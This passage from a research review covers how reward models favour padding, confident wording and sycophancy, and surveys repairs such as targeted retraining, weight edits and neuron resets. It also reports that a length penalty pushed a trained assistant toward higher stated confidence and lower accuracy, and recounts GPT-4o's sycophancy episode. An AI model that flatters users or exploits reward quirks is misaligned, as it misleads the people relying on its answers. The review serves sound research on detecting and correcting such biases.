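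The choice of pairs may matter more than the guidance. Without guidance, Mixtral agreed with people on 65.1% of these 200 pairs, compared with 52.6% in the main experiment.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o chose between two summaries and explained its choice, and a writer model then used the explanation to write a better summary. When GPT-4o was also the writer, the changes it made with this feedback matched people's ranking of the factors moderately well (a Kendall's tau of 0.45). Without feedback, tau was −0.07 or −0.29, depending on the procedure. The direction was the same for the two other writers, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Tulu, but these correlations cover only a few factors and are imprecise.

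### Retraining the reward model

He and colleagues used the six behaviours they found with RewardExplainer, such as padding and polished wording, to build new training data. They kept the response people preferred and had GPT-4o add one of the behaviours to the rejected response. They then filtered out pairs in which the rejected response had become the better one, and trained the reward model further on the rest to teach it that padding, for example, does not make a worse answer better.

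More training data of any kind might help, so a control version received the same amount of ordinary preference data. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the original model, the control and the targeted version. The first two benchmarks test for biases and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
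| RM-Mistral 7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork V2 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The control accounts for most of the improvement on RewardHackBench, where the targeted data added only 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points more. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points. The attributions therefore seem to have helped the two weaker models, but the effect on Skywork is too small to matter much.

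The repair also depends on identifying biases correctly. One of the six behaviours is "credibility through quantified uncertainty", which means adding precise ranges or caveats to seem well calibrated. In the printed example, a user says that a model's accuracy should be around 70% and varies by about 2 points between runs. The "biased" answer adds an invented confidence level of 80–90%, which deserves a lower score. But an answer that repeated the 2-point variation would be better than one that left it out, and training against numerical uncertainty could teach a reward model to penalise both the invented confidence level and the variation the user reported.

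### Editing the weights or the neurons

Other repairs leave the training data alone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the reward model's final layer, which multiplies the internal activations by a list of weights w to produce the score. They start with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. For each one they estimate a direction C, along which the activations vary with the attribute, and replace the weights with

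w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

When λ is 1, this removes the weights' whole component along C, much like removing a bias direction from the activations. Smaller values remove part of it. If w is (−0.5, 1) and C is (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 1) for λ = 1 and (−0.25, 1) for λ = 0.5. The method uses the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy too much on held-out preference pairs.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top-ranked edits. Selecting the edits requires no human choices, and 100 unlabelled examples per subset led to the same selection as the full set in 89% of trials. But without human choices, the method can't tell a bias from a sound preference. Even if longer answers in a dataset are better, a strong link between length and reward makes the method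 more likely to remove that link.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, from 32.8% to 50.8% on style conflicts taken from Chatbot Arena, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The first two gains may overstate the improvement. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the better response is the plainer one, so a reward model can score well just by preferring plain text.

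Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show how large this problem can be. They tested three repairs on the FsfairX reward model and reported the results for every part of RM-Bench. In the easy part, the better response is also the more stylish one.

| Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
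| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Subtracting the trend with length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Resetting neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Subtracting the length trend from the rewards raised accuracy on the hard part by 30 points, lowered it on the easy part by 29, and left the overall score unchanged. The reward model now favoured plain answers instead of stylish ones.

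Shinoda and colleagues propose resetting the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a response, they set those neurons to their median values, as if every response were average on these features. The method avoids the trade-off in the table largely because it changes so little. In FsfairX, it altered 0.085% of neurons, and the model preferred the longer response 63.4% of the time, compared with 63.2% before. In GRM, a smaller reward model, it altered 1.7% of neurons and lowered that share from 54.9% to 51.7%.

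Liu and colleagues provide better evidence for their method by training one assistant with the original reward model and another with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the results.

| Assistant | Trained with | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Not trained further | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| | Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
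| | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Not trained further | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| | Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The edits reduced verbosity and sycophancy without lowering quality, at least by one model's judgment. The table doesn't include confidence or factual accuracy, which both matter when developers correct for length.

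### When a repair moves the bias

*Reward Bias Substitution* makes the main argument against repairing one factor at a time: if a developer removes one undeserved bonus, the assistant may learn to exploit another. In this invented example, a system picks the highest-scoring of three responses.

| Response | Quality | Bonus for length | Bonus for confidence | Score | Score without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
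| Long, careful, right | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Short, confident, wrong | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Short, hedged, right | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With both bonuses, the system picks the long, correct answer, partly for a bad reason, its length. Removing the length bonus makes it pick the wrong answer, even though the repair would look perfect on a test of pairs that differ only in length.

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and a length penalty:

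reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. Raising λ from 0 to 8 changed length as intended, but it also changed other measures.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
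| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. With λ at 0, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty, not the training itself, caused the changes.

The experiment clearly shows that the penalty did harm, but it is weaker evidence that the assistant swapped one bias for another. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy even if the reward model didn't favor confidence. The penalty was also severe, and a milder one might do less damage. With λ at 8, an answer 30 tokens shorter gains 2.4 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 92% chance of being preferred.

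The redirection is also hard to predict. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, although a length penalty might have been expected to increase it. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts, answers that sided with a user whom others had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

The researchers also re-tested a published repair that subtracts the length trend from rewards. On a set of general prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas training compares responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, four of the five repaired models penalised length, and in three of them the penalty was stronger than the original length bias, whether that bias had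 been for or against length. Accuracy also fell by 3.6 points when one of the repaired models was used to select answers to maths problems.

Ordinary tests miss such failures because, as the paper proves, a successful repair, a substitution and an overcorrection can give identical results on a fixed set of responses, even if the true quality of every response is known. The proof holds the reward model and the test set constant and varies only the assistant that training starts from. Different assistants tend to write different responses, and a fixed test set may not contain the ones that training will favour.

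Developers should test a repaired reward by using it to select responses or to train an assistant briefly. They should then measure the true quality of the resulting responses and any biases the repair did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting assistants. They should also report whether the repair changed the scale of the scores, since doubling every score keeps the rankings the same but strengthens the reward's effect on training.

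None of the 30 published repairs in the paper's survey came with this evidence. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, though in some cases the drop appeared only when the researchers re-tested the repair. Studies of another 12 reported better quality after training or selection but tracked too few other biases, and studies of the remaining 13 did not measure quality at that stage.

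Even the full procedure can only rule out substitution among the factors that researchers measure. An automated search comparing responses from before and after the repair might find a new pattern that nobody had thought to track.

### Whose preference should prevail

An attribution can show that people and a reward model weigh a factor differently, but not which of them a developer should follow. The Chatbot Arena repair depended on judging that the raters were wrong. Movva and colleagues call many of the votes "misaligned" because raters rewarded help with harmful requests, and the safety benchmark counts refusals of such requests as correct. The rise to 46.2% therefore shows that the reward model moved towards the researchers' standard and away from the raters'.

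There is a good case for overruling raters when a response helps someone injure other people, because the rater doesn't bear the harm. The case is weaker for raters' preference for sexual content over responses that avoid it, which Movva and colleagues also class as potentially unsafe. Sexual role-play between a consenting adult and a chatbot may harm nobody else. A company can still make a product decision not to offer it, but it wouldn't be correcting a mistake by the raters.

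In the sycophancy case, OpenAI first deferred to its users and then overruled them. It initially explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this view, the conflict is partly between what the same person wants at different times. Someone may give a thumbs-up because they enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant, but that rating won't reflect their regret if they later lose their savings.

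Sometimes the judge's preference is more defensible than the human raters'. DSArena's users chose the report with better figures over the one that the judges considered more correct. If the judges were right about correctness, training them to match users would have made them worse at noticing errors. Unlike a preference for jokes or bullet points, the judges' view of correctness can be checked against the data.

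Disagreements over taste don't have to be settled in anyone's favor. In its statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Movva and colleagues suggest letting people's choices adjust low-risk features, such as whether answers use paragraphs or lists, while keeping political content the same for everyone so that the assistant doesn't simply reinforce each user's views.

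*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) goes further by letting people correct what a model has inferred about them. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 to 15 named dimensions, such as the emotional depth of a film. After someone makes a choice, the system shows in plain language what it would infer, for example that the person likes emotional films. The person can accept the inference, delete it or change its strength, and the model adjusts its estimate of their preferences accordingly.

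Suppose a person's three choices imply values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 for emotional depth, and the person deletes the second inference. The deleted value counts as zero, so the average falls from 0.4 to (0.6 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.33. The fitting procedure then pulls the weight for emotional depth towards this corrected average while still fitting the weights to the person's choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 people on films. Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of held-out choices, and people's edits improved them further. This check matters because people can explain choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed. Edits that were only plausible stories should not have helped predict later choices.

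Neither experiment tested the method on chatbot responses, where it may work less well. The named dimensions captured about 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot responses. Even if a user corrected every inference on the list, the corrections would not address most of the differences between two responses.
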